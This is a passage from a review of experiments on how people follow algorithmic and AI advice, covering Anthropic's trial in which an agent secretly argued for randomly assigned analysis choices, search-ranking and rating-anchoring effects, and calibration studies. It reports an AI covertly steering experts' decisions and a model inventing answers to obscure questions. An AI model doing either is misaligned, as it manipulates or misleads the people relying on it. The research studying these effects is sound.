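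Bao and colleagues suggest that people may take consistency as a sign of expertise, since an algorithm that explores little keeps recommending the same boxes. Consistency would be a poor guide to quality here, because the more exploratory advice also helped. Both this experiment and the disaster-relief experiment count against the idea that people accept an aid only if it chooses the way they do.

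### Anthropic's trial with professional analysts

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, a post about a randomised trial of advice about method. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure. The participants were 50 practitioners of *causal inference*, the use of statistics to work out what causes what.

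The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, for about an hour. They had to estimate whether a paid advisory service had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and then recommend whether to expand or end it. About 40% of the members had enrolled. The board wanted a gain of roughly 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. As Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*, the analysts faced four decisions about method, each with two defensible options:

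- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost.
- **Comparison:** the change over time on enrolled farms against the change on other farms, or a direct comparison of the two groups that adjusts for their known differences.
- **Coverage:** the effect on enrolled farms only, or on the whole membership.
- **Weighting:** every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily.

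These choices could decide the recommendation. Suppose that nine small farms each gain 2%, and one large farm, which produces as much as those nine combined, gains 8%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 2.6% and the service fails the board's test. If each farm counts in proportion to its output, the average gain is 5% and the service passes.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option as its own view. The instructions barred it from lying, inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, but allowed it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that view. A fifth coin flip determined its view on the final recommendation.

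The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the figure for each decision: 92% for the outcome, 90% for weighting, 82% for the comparison and 81% for coverage. Analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, and even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (60 to 83) is a very large effect.

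The agent's view on the final recommendation had much less influence. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it was opposed. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the agent's view on this question had any effect. By this stage most analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less to argue about.

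But the earlier decisions had helped to produce that estimate. The analysts were better at resisting a push towards a conclusion than a series of smaller choices that led to it. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

### Did the agent change minds or fill a gap?

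According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its view before the analyst had committed to one in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring.

Anchoring cannot explain why analysts switched sides after they had already taken one. 新智元 reports 38 cases in which an analyst took a side before hearing the agent's. The analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan, but gave way after the agent argued for different choices on two points. The comparison is fair because the coin flip determined whether the agent agreed. Although 38 cases is a small sample, the effect was far too large to put down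 to chance.

As with the renters and the randomly placed label, switching was not necessarily a mistake. An analyst could reasonably have found the agent's arguments persuasive, and a reviewer looking for errors in the result would find none. But the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so analysts usually heard a good case for only one option and had little basis for comparing the two.

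Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the recommendation in any answer. Those who had followed it on all four decisions were about as confident as the rest (71 versus 73 out of 100).

These figures are weaker evidence of unconscious influence than some of the press coverage suggested. The survey asked analysts why they had chosen one option over the other, and they could naturally answer with a reason without saying where it came from. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Someone persuaded by a colleague might repeat the colleague's argument and feel that the conclusion was now their own. The result does support Turner's more modest point that asking people how much they relied on an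 AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six analysts guessed the experiment was about the AI's influence on people, but none suspected that the agent's views had been assigned at random. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect analysts from that influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The trial had only 50 analysts, though, so it could have missed a moderate difference between them.

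### The analysts who worked alone

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved the agent found serious errors in method or code in 6 of these 11, compared with 3 of the 50 done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Keeping the agent away to protect the analysts' independence would therefore have made serious errors more common and the work slower.

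It is hard to say how much harm this did. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in errors, even in groups this small, but 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in ability or in their approach to the task. The coin flips that protected the main results against such differences do not protect this comparison.

An agent can also help people finish work that they cannot judge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more.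 Even so, the low error rate in Anthropic's trial may not carry over to people with less training or to tasks the agent handles less well.

### How far the trial's results extend

All 50 analysts did the same task with synthetic data. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and Wright suggests that experienced farmers or members of a cooperative's board might have been harder to sway. Someone who knows how farms in the area differ would have their own reasons for preferring one measure of productivity. KIberblick also notes that nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' professional experience, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

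The hidden instructions are a larger limitation because they made the agent argue for one side. The 86% therefore shows how far analysts will follow an advocate. An agent that presented both options evenly might have had much less influence.

Even without assigned views, the agent was not neutral, and it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips at least divided the analysts between the options. If many firms gave similar problems to the same model, its usual choices could lead them all to the same options, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

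## Experiments on ranked lists and displayed scores

An aid that scores options usually presents them as a ranked list. People choose the first item far more often than the tenth, even when an experimenter has shuffled the order. The order therefore affects the choice, although the FDA's old rule preferred lists to single recommendations because lists seem to leave the choice open.

There are three main explanations. People look at the top of a list first and may never reach the bottom. They may take a high rank as evidence of quality. The displayed position or score may also anchor their own opinion of the item.

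A simple model describes what happens if only looking matters:

chance of a click = chance that a person looks at the item × the item's appeal

Appeal here means the chance that someone who looks at an item will click on it. Suppose two job applicants both have an appeal of 0.4, but 90% of recruiters look at the one ranked first and 30% look at the one ranked tenth. Then 36% of recruiters click on the first applicant and 12% click on the other. A system that learned from these clicks would wrongly treat the first applicant as three times as appealing and keep them at the top.

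If recruiters also treat rank as evidence, or anchor on it, an applicant's appeal depends on position. The first applicant's appeal might rise to 0.5, raising their share of clicks to 45%. Researchers cannot separate these effects using click counts alone. They also need to know where people looked, or what they thought of an item after examining it.

### Search results in the wrong order

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007, *In Google we trust*) tracked the eye movements of students using Google to answer questions. Some students saw the results in their normal order, some with the first two swapped, and some with the whole page reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant.

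*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a companion paper by the same team, gives more detail. Separate judges rated how relevant each description was. The table covers pages where the top two results were swapped and students clicked exactly one of those two links.

| Link the judges rated more relevant | Clicked only the first link | Clicked only the second link |
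|---|---|---|
| The first | 15 | 1 |
| The second | 10 | 7 |

When students chose between Google's first two results, they picked the better link 15 times out of 16 if it came first but only 7 times out of 17 if it came second. They looked at the two descriptions about equally often, so Joachims and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google to put the better link on top.

But students who looked at both links did not necessarily compare them before choosing. In an earlier phase with unaltered results, students who clicked the first link had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time, though the true figure may be a little higher because the eye tracker missed some looks. In the other cases, students may have clicked the first link because it seemed good enough, a strategy called *satisficing*. Trust in Google could be one reason they stopped early, and wanting to save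 time could be another.

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, ran a similar experiment with 30 science students in Dublin and an imitation of Google. Google's top-ranked result received 70% of first clicks when it appeared at the top of the page and 10% when it appeared at the bottom. Its tenth-ranked result received 41% at the top and 2% at the bottom. Another 14 students, who saw the results in random order, mostly agreed with Google about which were best, so people who looked could see the differences in quality. Keane and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same bias in plain text lists, which suggests that trust in a search engine does not fully explain it.

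People partly correct for a bad order. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of the results, the average position of the links students clicked moved from 2.7 to 4.0, but those links were still less relevant than the ones students chose from normal pages. The chance that someone looks at an item therefore depends on its position and on the quality of the items above it. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people searched for longer and were less likely to find the right result when it was low on the page.

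*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a German replication by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, found a weaker bias in 25 students tested in 2016. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was moved to second place and about 50% when it was moved to the bottom. Position had more effect than relevance on where students looked, but relevance had more effect on what they clicked. This fits the idea that rank mainly directs attention.

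Most of these students were taking courses related to library and information studies, so they may have been unusually good at searching. They also rated the results after finishing each task, so they might have rated a page as relevant because it had given them the answer. The original team avoided this problem by using separate judges.

### Hotels in random order

Search experiments are small, and clicking on a search result takes almost no effort. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) analysed a much larger experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in its usual order and others in random order. Ursu's 2016 dissertation describes the data, which cover 166,036 searches over eight months. About a third of the searches produced a random list.

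On the random lists, the hotels at the top were no better on average than those at the bottom, but they still received more clicks. A hotel in the first five positions was about 6 percentage points more likely to receive a click than one in position 21 or below. This is a large difference, since customers clicked on only about 4% of the hotels listed.

Once customers had clicked on a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. They booked about 7% of the hotels they clicked on, and the difference in booking rate between the first five positions and the lowest ones was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. After seeing more photographs and reviews on a hotel's page, customers therefore seem to have judged the hotel on its merits. If a high rank had anchored their opinion, they should have booked the top hotels more often after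 clicking on them.

On Expedia's usual lists, by contrast, higher-ranked hotels received more clicks and more bookings per click, because Expedia tries to put the hotels that suit customers best at the top. A researcher with only these data could easily mistake the effect of the hotels' quality for an effect of rank.

Customers could still have clicked on the top hotels because they expected them to be better. To test this, Ursu used advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels, which Expedia often placed in fixed positions such as the fifth. An advertisement there pushes the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the screen without changing its rank among the hotels. The advertisement should make no difference if customers care only about that rank, but the hotel lost clicks, as it should if looking further down takes effort.

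Ursu concludes that rankings work by reducing the effort of searching. The advertisement test is slightly less reliable than the random order, because an advertisement could also draw attention away from the hotel below it, and customers may judge a hotel's rank by its place on the screen without counting hotels. The data also exclude searches without a click, so they leave out customers who looked at a random list and gave up.

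Ursu estimates that moving down one position reduces a hotel's chances as much as adding $1.92 to its price, which averaged about $160 a night. Some earlier estimates, made without randomly ordered lists, were as high as $35. The effect of one position is small, but a hotel near the bottom of a page could be 20 or 30 positions below the top.

### Predicted ratings as anchors

Seeing a predicted rating can pull people's own ratings towards it. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) found this effect in three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes. They manipulated the predicted ratings that people saw and then asked for people's own ratings. A streaming service's prediction that a viewer will give a film four stars could therefore affect the viewer's rating even after they have watched the film and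 know how much they enjoyed it.

Attention cannot explain this result, because everyone rated a programme they had been given. It would make sense for people to treat the prediction as evidence before watching, but much less sense immediately afterwards. Anchoring is therefore the most natural explanation, though people might also have used the prediction to decide what "four stars" should mean, which would have changed how they used the scale rather than how much they enjoyed the programme.

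Asking people to put a price on an item reduces this ambiguity. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants saw random ratings of one to five stars for songs but believed that a system had predicted the ratings from their own tastes. Each extra star increased the amount they were willing to pay by 12% to 17% on average.

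Like the coin-flip label on the rental site, these stars deserved no weight, but participants had reason to think otherwise. They could check the stars by listening to samples before naming a price, but people can't tell from a short sample how much they will enjoy a song after hearing it ten times. The experiment shows that an invented score can raise what people will pay, but not how much of the increase came from anchoring and how much from a reasonable belief that the score was genuine.

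The hotel results do not contradict this, because Expedia's customers saw a position on a list, while the music listeners saw a score that supposedly described their own taste. A personal score is a much more direct claim than a list position about how much someone will like an item, and it has the same form as the rating they are about to give.

### Search results about political candidates

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change political preferences, an effect they called the *search engine manipulation effect*. Participants said which candidate they preferred, used a mock search engine, and then chose again. Everyone could read the same pages, but one group saw those favouring one candidate first and another saw those favouring the opponent first. The experiments included 4,556 people in the United States and India.

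All 60 comparisons in the five experiments favoured the candidate whose pages came first, according to *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?*, a sceptical column in The Daily Beast. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the effect, but its size is more controversial.

Epstein and Robertson measured the effect of a biased list by the percentage increase in the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate. Suppose 100 voters are split evenly and a biased list persuades 20 to change sides. The favoured candidate's support rises from 50 to 70, an increase of 40%. The candidate also wins by 40 percentage points, 70 to 30, although only 20% of voters changed their minds.

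In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that Epstein and Robertson describe this figure as the proportion of undecided voters whom rankings can sway, although it adds together the shifts towards each candidate. In the first experiment, the figure was 48%. Support for candidate A rose from 8 to 22 out of 34 in the group whose list favoured her, but support for candidate B rose only from 23 to 24 in the group whose list favoured him.

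Groups with unbiased lists provide a better comparison, since reading about the candidates can change people's minds whatever the order. In a larger online experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, Zweig calculates a shift of 25% of the group towards A when the list favoured her and 13% towards B when it favoured him. The group with the unbiased list shifted 6% towards A, so each biased list moved about 19% of people by comparison, a substantial effect. But the participants were choosing between two Australian politicians they knew little about and could not vote for.

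In the experiment in India, held just before a real election with three candidates, the lists increased support for the favoured candidate by only 2% to 4% of all participants, according to Zweig. Even this small effect could decide a close election, but the effect is uncertain because the experiment had no group with an unbiased list. The often-quoted figures of 20% and 80% also come from this experiment. The 20% figure leaves out people who started with the favoured candidate and then moved away. The 80% figure comes from one of many demographic groups the researchers examined, so it could be largely due to chance.

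Later experiments have repeated the basic finding, but Epstein led several of the main ones. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues report a figure of 39.0% in a replication. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), Epstein and Li tested people who had said beforehand that they did not have strong beliefs about the topic. They found increases of 25.0% for opinions on artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

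In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the number of people choosing the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of the 246 who saw biased lists. The reported 25% increase is thus a net change of about 13% of that group. The bias was noticed by 38.2% of them. Noticing it may not help much, because Epstein and Li report that in the 2015 research, the few people who recognised the bias shifted further than the rest.

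People with firm opinions may react differently. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) describes an experiment in which 257 such people searched for information on a debated topic. Biased results tended to make them read more material that opposed their views, but 19% of participants abandoned the search. The researchers suspect the results provoked a backlash. An experiment that counts only people who finish searching could overestimate how persuasive a biased list is.

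These shifts can happen even if no one trusts the search engine or anchors on a position. Someone who reads the first five pages and finds that they all favour one candidate has good reason to think better of that candidate. Their mistake, if they make one, is to assume that those pages are typical of what has been written. A biased list of arguments is more misleading than a shuffled list of hotels because readers can learn most of what matters about a hotel from its own page, but can't learn one side's arguments by reading the other's carefully.

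### Better and worse shopping lists

Rankings can also help people choose well. Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested two shopping aids. One asked shoppers how much they cared about each feature and what minimum they would accept, then made a personal list of recommended products from their answers. The other let them compare selected products side by side. The results suggested that these tools can help shoppers make much better choices with much less effort. The comparison tool led people to consider fewer but better products.

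Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, found in five experiments that shoppers followed an algorithm's recommendations even when these were inferior, because they believed it knew more about the products than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues observed the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, but in their experiments the model was always the better choice.

The two shopping papers are compatible. In the first, the list was based on the shopper's own priorities, so a high rank was good evidence that a product would suit them. In the second, a recommendation could conflict with what the shopper would otherwise have preferred. The two kinds of advice may look identical on a screen, but shoppers who follow both will do well with the first and badly with the second.

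Sellers also have a reason to recommend products too widely. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) shows how this can be profitable even when customers understand what the seller is doing. In a simplified example, a product costs $30 to supply. Flexible customers value it at $80. Picky customers value it at $100 if it suits them and $20 if it does not, but they cannot tell in advance whether it will. If the seller recommends it to picky customers only when it suits them, they would pay $100, but the seller has to charge $80 to sell to flexible customers too.

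The seller can do better by adding one bad match for every three good ones. A picky customer who receives a recommendation now expects a value of $80 (three quarters of $100 plus one quarter of $20), so they will still buy at that price. The seller makes more sales, but a quarter of the picky buyers get a product worth less to them than it cost to supply. It isn't irrational for picky customers to follow the recommendation, but on average it no longer leaves them better off than buying nothing.

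### When following a ranking makes sense

Stopping near the top of a list is reasonable when the expected benefit of looking further doesn't justify the effort. Suppose a traveller has found an acceptable hotel and would pay $2 to avoid reading another listing. If the next listing has a 5% chance of saving them $30, reading it is worth $1.50 on average, so they should stop. If the chance is 10%, reading it is worth $3, so they should continue.

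When a list puts the best options first, the chance that a hotel is a bargain usually falls as the traveller moves down, so it is sensible to stop early. On a random list, the tenth hotel is as likely to be a bargain as the second. Expedia's customers did not know which kind of list they had, so those who stopped early on a random list were not necessarily careless.

People have less reason to follow a ranking once they have examined the options. If a site ranks hotels by price and star rating, and a traveller has already compared both, choosing a hotel partly because it came first counts the same facts twice. Rank deserves further weight only if it reflects something the traveller cannot see, such as how often previous guests complained. It deserves less if hotels can pay for a higher place.

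Stopping early in a ranked list can harm someone other than the person reading it. A traveller who misses a better hotel is the only one affected. But when a recruiter reads only the first ten of 200 applications, they may still hire someone good and save a day's work, while the applicant in eleventh place loses any chance of the job, even if the difference between their score and the tenth applicant's was too small to mean anything.

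## Experiments that measure confidence

Someone who accepts a recommendation may be convinced by it or just guessing, and the choice looks the same either way. Some experiments therefore ask people how sure they are before they see the advice, after they see it, or both. Researchers can then study confidence as both a cause and an effect of reliance. It could be a cause because people who feel sure have less reason to take advice.

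### How researchers calculate calibration

Experiments usually ask people to give the chance that their answer is right as a percentage. With two possible answers, the scale normally starts at about 50%, since anyone who thinks their answer is less likely than that to be right should pick the other one. Some experiments use a five-point scale, which can show that confidence rose or fell but not whether it was justified, because a rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular share of right answers. Others wait until the end and ask people how many questions they think they got right.

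*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this figure, so many researchers also use the *expected calibration error*, which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are You Really Sure?* They group a person's answers by stated confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, ignoring their direction and giving more weight to groups with more answers. Here is a hypothetical person who answers 20 questions:

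| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 8 | −20 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | +20 points |
| All (average 75%) | 20 | 15 | 0 |

This person was 20 points too cautious on half the questions and 20 points too sure on the other half. Their overconfidence is therefore zero, but their expected calibration error is (10/20) × 20 + (10/20) × 20 = 20 points.

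People's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help them decide when to follow an aid. Suppose someone answers 20 questions, says they are 75% confident in every answer, and gets 15 right. Their calibration error is zero, but their confidence doesn't help them choose which answers to keep. If an aid is right 80% of the time on every kind of question, their best policy is to follow it throughout and get 16 right. Suppose another person is 60% confident on ten questions and gets six right, and is 90% confident on the other ten and gets nine right. This person is equally well calibrated, but can get 17 right by following the aid on the first ten questions and keeping their own answers to the rest.

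The calibration measure is unreliable for a person who answers only a few questions. Someone who is right 90% of the time when 90% confident has less than a 50% chance of getting exactly nine out of ten such answers right. Because the measure counts a gap between confidence and accuracy in either direction as an error, chance makes people look worse calibrated than they are. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, as long as everyone answers the same number of questions.

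### Does confidence make people reject advice?

By Bayes' rule, people who overrate their own answers will reject advice they should take. Several experiments have looked for this pattern.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 master's students to pick the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the student and the AI disagreed, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence, after controlling for whether the student and the AI were right.

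The confident students may have had good reason to keep their answers, which were more likely to be right. But the group probably followed the AI too little. Students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, while the weaker of the two AIs had solved 10 out of 16 (62.5%). The analysis of confidence was an afterthought, and confidence was not assigned at random, so an easy puzzle could have made a student both more confident and more likely to be right.

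He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people who are poor at a task overestimate their performance, leads to underreliance. In their experiment, 249 people answered difficult logic questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The AI was right on four questions in each batch of six. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had finally got right. The table shows the results for the first batch.

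| Participants' estimate of their own score | Switched to the AI when they disagreed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Correct | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely on the AI too little. But participants estimated their final score, after any changes they made on seeing the advice, so relying too little could itself make someone count as overconfident. Suppose two people each have three right answers before seeing the advice, and each expects to finish with four. One switches to a correct recommendation, finishes with four and counts as accurate. The other rejects it, finishes with three and counts as overconfident, even though the two differed only in their reliance.

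The experiment also gave half the participants a tutorial that showed them the right answers to four questions and explained their mistakes. Among people whose first estimate of their own score had been wrong, the average error in that estimate fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves improved slightly, from 46% to 51% correct, though this could be chance. The scores of those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made this second group feel superior to the AI.

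A simpler explanation for part of that fall is luck. People who did better than they expected on six questions were probably lucky on some of them, and would tend to do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second batch.

### Calibrating people before they see advice

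If miscalibrated confidence causes poor reliance, correcting it should help. Ma and colleagues tested this in three studies in which people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from a profile that included age, education and occupation. In the first study, with 94 participants, people with larger calibration errors also made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This doesn't show that miscalibration caused the wrong decisions, because people who are bad at the task would show the same pattern.

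The second study left out the AI and compared three ways of improving calibration among 241 people. One group had to say why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another could bet coins on each answer. The third first did 20 practice questions and saw the right answers and a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. All three groups made more accurate predictions than people who had no help, but only the first and third were better calibrated. Thinking of reasons they might be wrong was the most tiring. People who had no help were the worst calibrated, yet they considered their confidence more appropriate than the first and third groups considered theirs.

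In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half first did the practice questions with feedback. This group was better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They made fewer wrong decisions when the AI was right, but no fewer when it was wrong. Their final decisions were more accurate than the other group's and the AI's.

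Ma and colleagues count this as a reduction in underreliance, but practice may explain much of it. People who had seen the answers to 20 extra questions were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice. A person who starts with the right answer and agrees with the AI cannot underrely on it, so better unaided answers lower measured underreliance even if people use advice the same way. When the person and the AI initially disagreed, accuracy did not improve significantly, nor did the rate of switching change. The training made people better at the task and better calibrated, but it is not clear that it made them better at using advice.

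Following the more confident party helped when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. But the trained group made more errors than the untrained one when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

### How wrong advice affects "I don't know"

Most experiments make people answer every question, so they cannot show whether advice discourages people from admitting ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The researchers chose details they expected to be scarce in online text so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash,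 would invent an answer.

In experiment 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used answers it had given earlier. Experiment 2 included a confidence question for everyone and introduced payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In experiment 3, the confidence question was dropped and participants were reminded of the payment each time. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically.

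| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

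Experiment 1b had the largest fall in "I don't know" answers, from 44% to 3%. Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, and the average in its unpaid groups rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Without AI, people's average confidence of 30 was close to their accuracy of 28%. With AI, their confidence was 76 and their accuracy 10%, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. This figure is approximate because the question asked how confident people were without defining the scale as a probability. People said "I don't know" much less often in experiment 2 than in the others, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing.

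Payment had a modest effect. In experiment 3, it reduced the number of questions on which people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised "I don't know" answers by 6 percentage points with AI and 9 without. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in the three experiments that tested it. People with AI still answered far too often. At the rates in experiment 3, they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

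### What the choice of questions allows

Because the advice was almost always wrong, the results show that people gave up right answers for it. Uninformative advice should leave people who know the answer as accurate as before, but the share of right answers fell by about two thirds. Of the 18 prepared answers, one was acceptable (that a cartoon turtle was green) and another was partly right (that the football team wore white with dark blue trim), so someone who copied them all would have scored between 6% and 11%. People with AI scored 9%, about the same as if they had copied every answer.

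The results do not show that AI makes people less accurate in general. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the questions. All three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. If people had copied a model that got five of the six right, their accuracy would have risen to 83%. "I don't know" answers would presumably have fallen just as far, but that drop would not have caused concern.

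Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the design rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Delegating could not have helped participants, but they did not know that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. Like the renters who saw a randomly placed label, they could reasonably have expected the advice to be informative. A person who has found chatbots good at film trivia has no obvious reason to expect one to fail on a question about a hairstyle. Confidence of 76 would be reasonable if the AI were usually right about such things, so the experiments are stronger evidence that people cannot detect plausible made-up answers than that they reason badly about the information they have.

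The results also look very different from those of the estimation experiments, in which people first committed to a figure and then typically moved only 39% of the way towards the advice. Many of the film participants probably had no answer of their own to defend, and they could not move part of the way towards the advice when the answer was a hairstyle.

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for people letting an AI's answer override their own judgment. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was accurate. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the pattern. Because confidence rose in these experiments even after errors, the film results do not depend entirely on one set of obscure questions. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined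 to answer.

Useful advice can leave people overconfident too. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those used in law-school admissions. In the first, with 246 people, a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but participants still overestimated their scores by about 4. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this tendency was reduced or absent among people with AI, possibly because they judged their performance by the quality of the finished answers, which was similar whatever their own ability.

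### When advice lowers confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice that conflicts with a person's own answer normally makes them less sure, so the rise in confidence in the film experiments is surprising. They suggest that a fluent answer may have led people to stop deliberating too early.

The average could also have risen because most people had no answer of their own. Suppose ten people are asked a question about a film. Eight have no idea and would rate their confidence at 10, while two remember the scene and would say 80. An AI then gives a wrong answer. The eight accept it and say 80, and the two keep their own answer but drop to 60. Average confidence rises from 24 to 76, even though both people who disagreed with the AI became less sure. The film experiments compared people with and without AI, so they could detect the rise in the average but not a fall among those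 who already had an answer.

People should also lose confidence when they disagree with a good aid. In the earlier example, a person was 70% sure of option A when an aid that was right 80% of the time recommended B. By Bayes' rule, a person who switches to B should then be about 63% sure, only slightly less than before, while one who keeps A should be only about 37% sure. People who reject such advice should therefore lose more confidence than people who accept it. When the advice is wrong, those who reject it will have the right answer but too little confidence in it.

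Averages can hide these opposite changes in confidence. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 out of 5 to 3.61. Some students may have become more confident when the AI's answer matched theirs, while others became less confident when it differed.

### Explanations that sound convincing

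The way an aid presents its answer can also affect people's confidence in it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

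Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect on people's confidence in their own final answers. The students saw the AI's answer to a puzzle and then an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the image. Their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve.

Explanations do sometimes help people judge advice, however. In another experiment by the same team, 80 students answered verbal logic questions with help from an AI that was right on six out of ten. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. The students who saw explanations were more likely both to follow good advice and to reject bad advice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a picture. The two experiments also used different models, so the type of question may not be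 the only reason their results differed.

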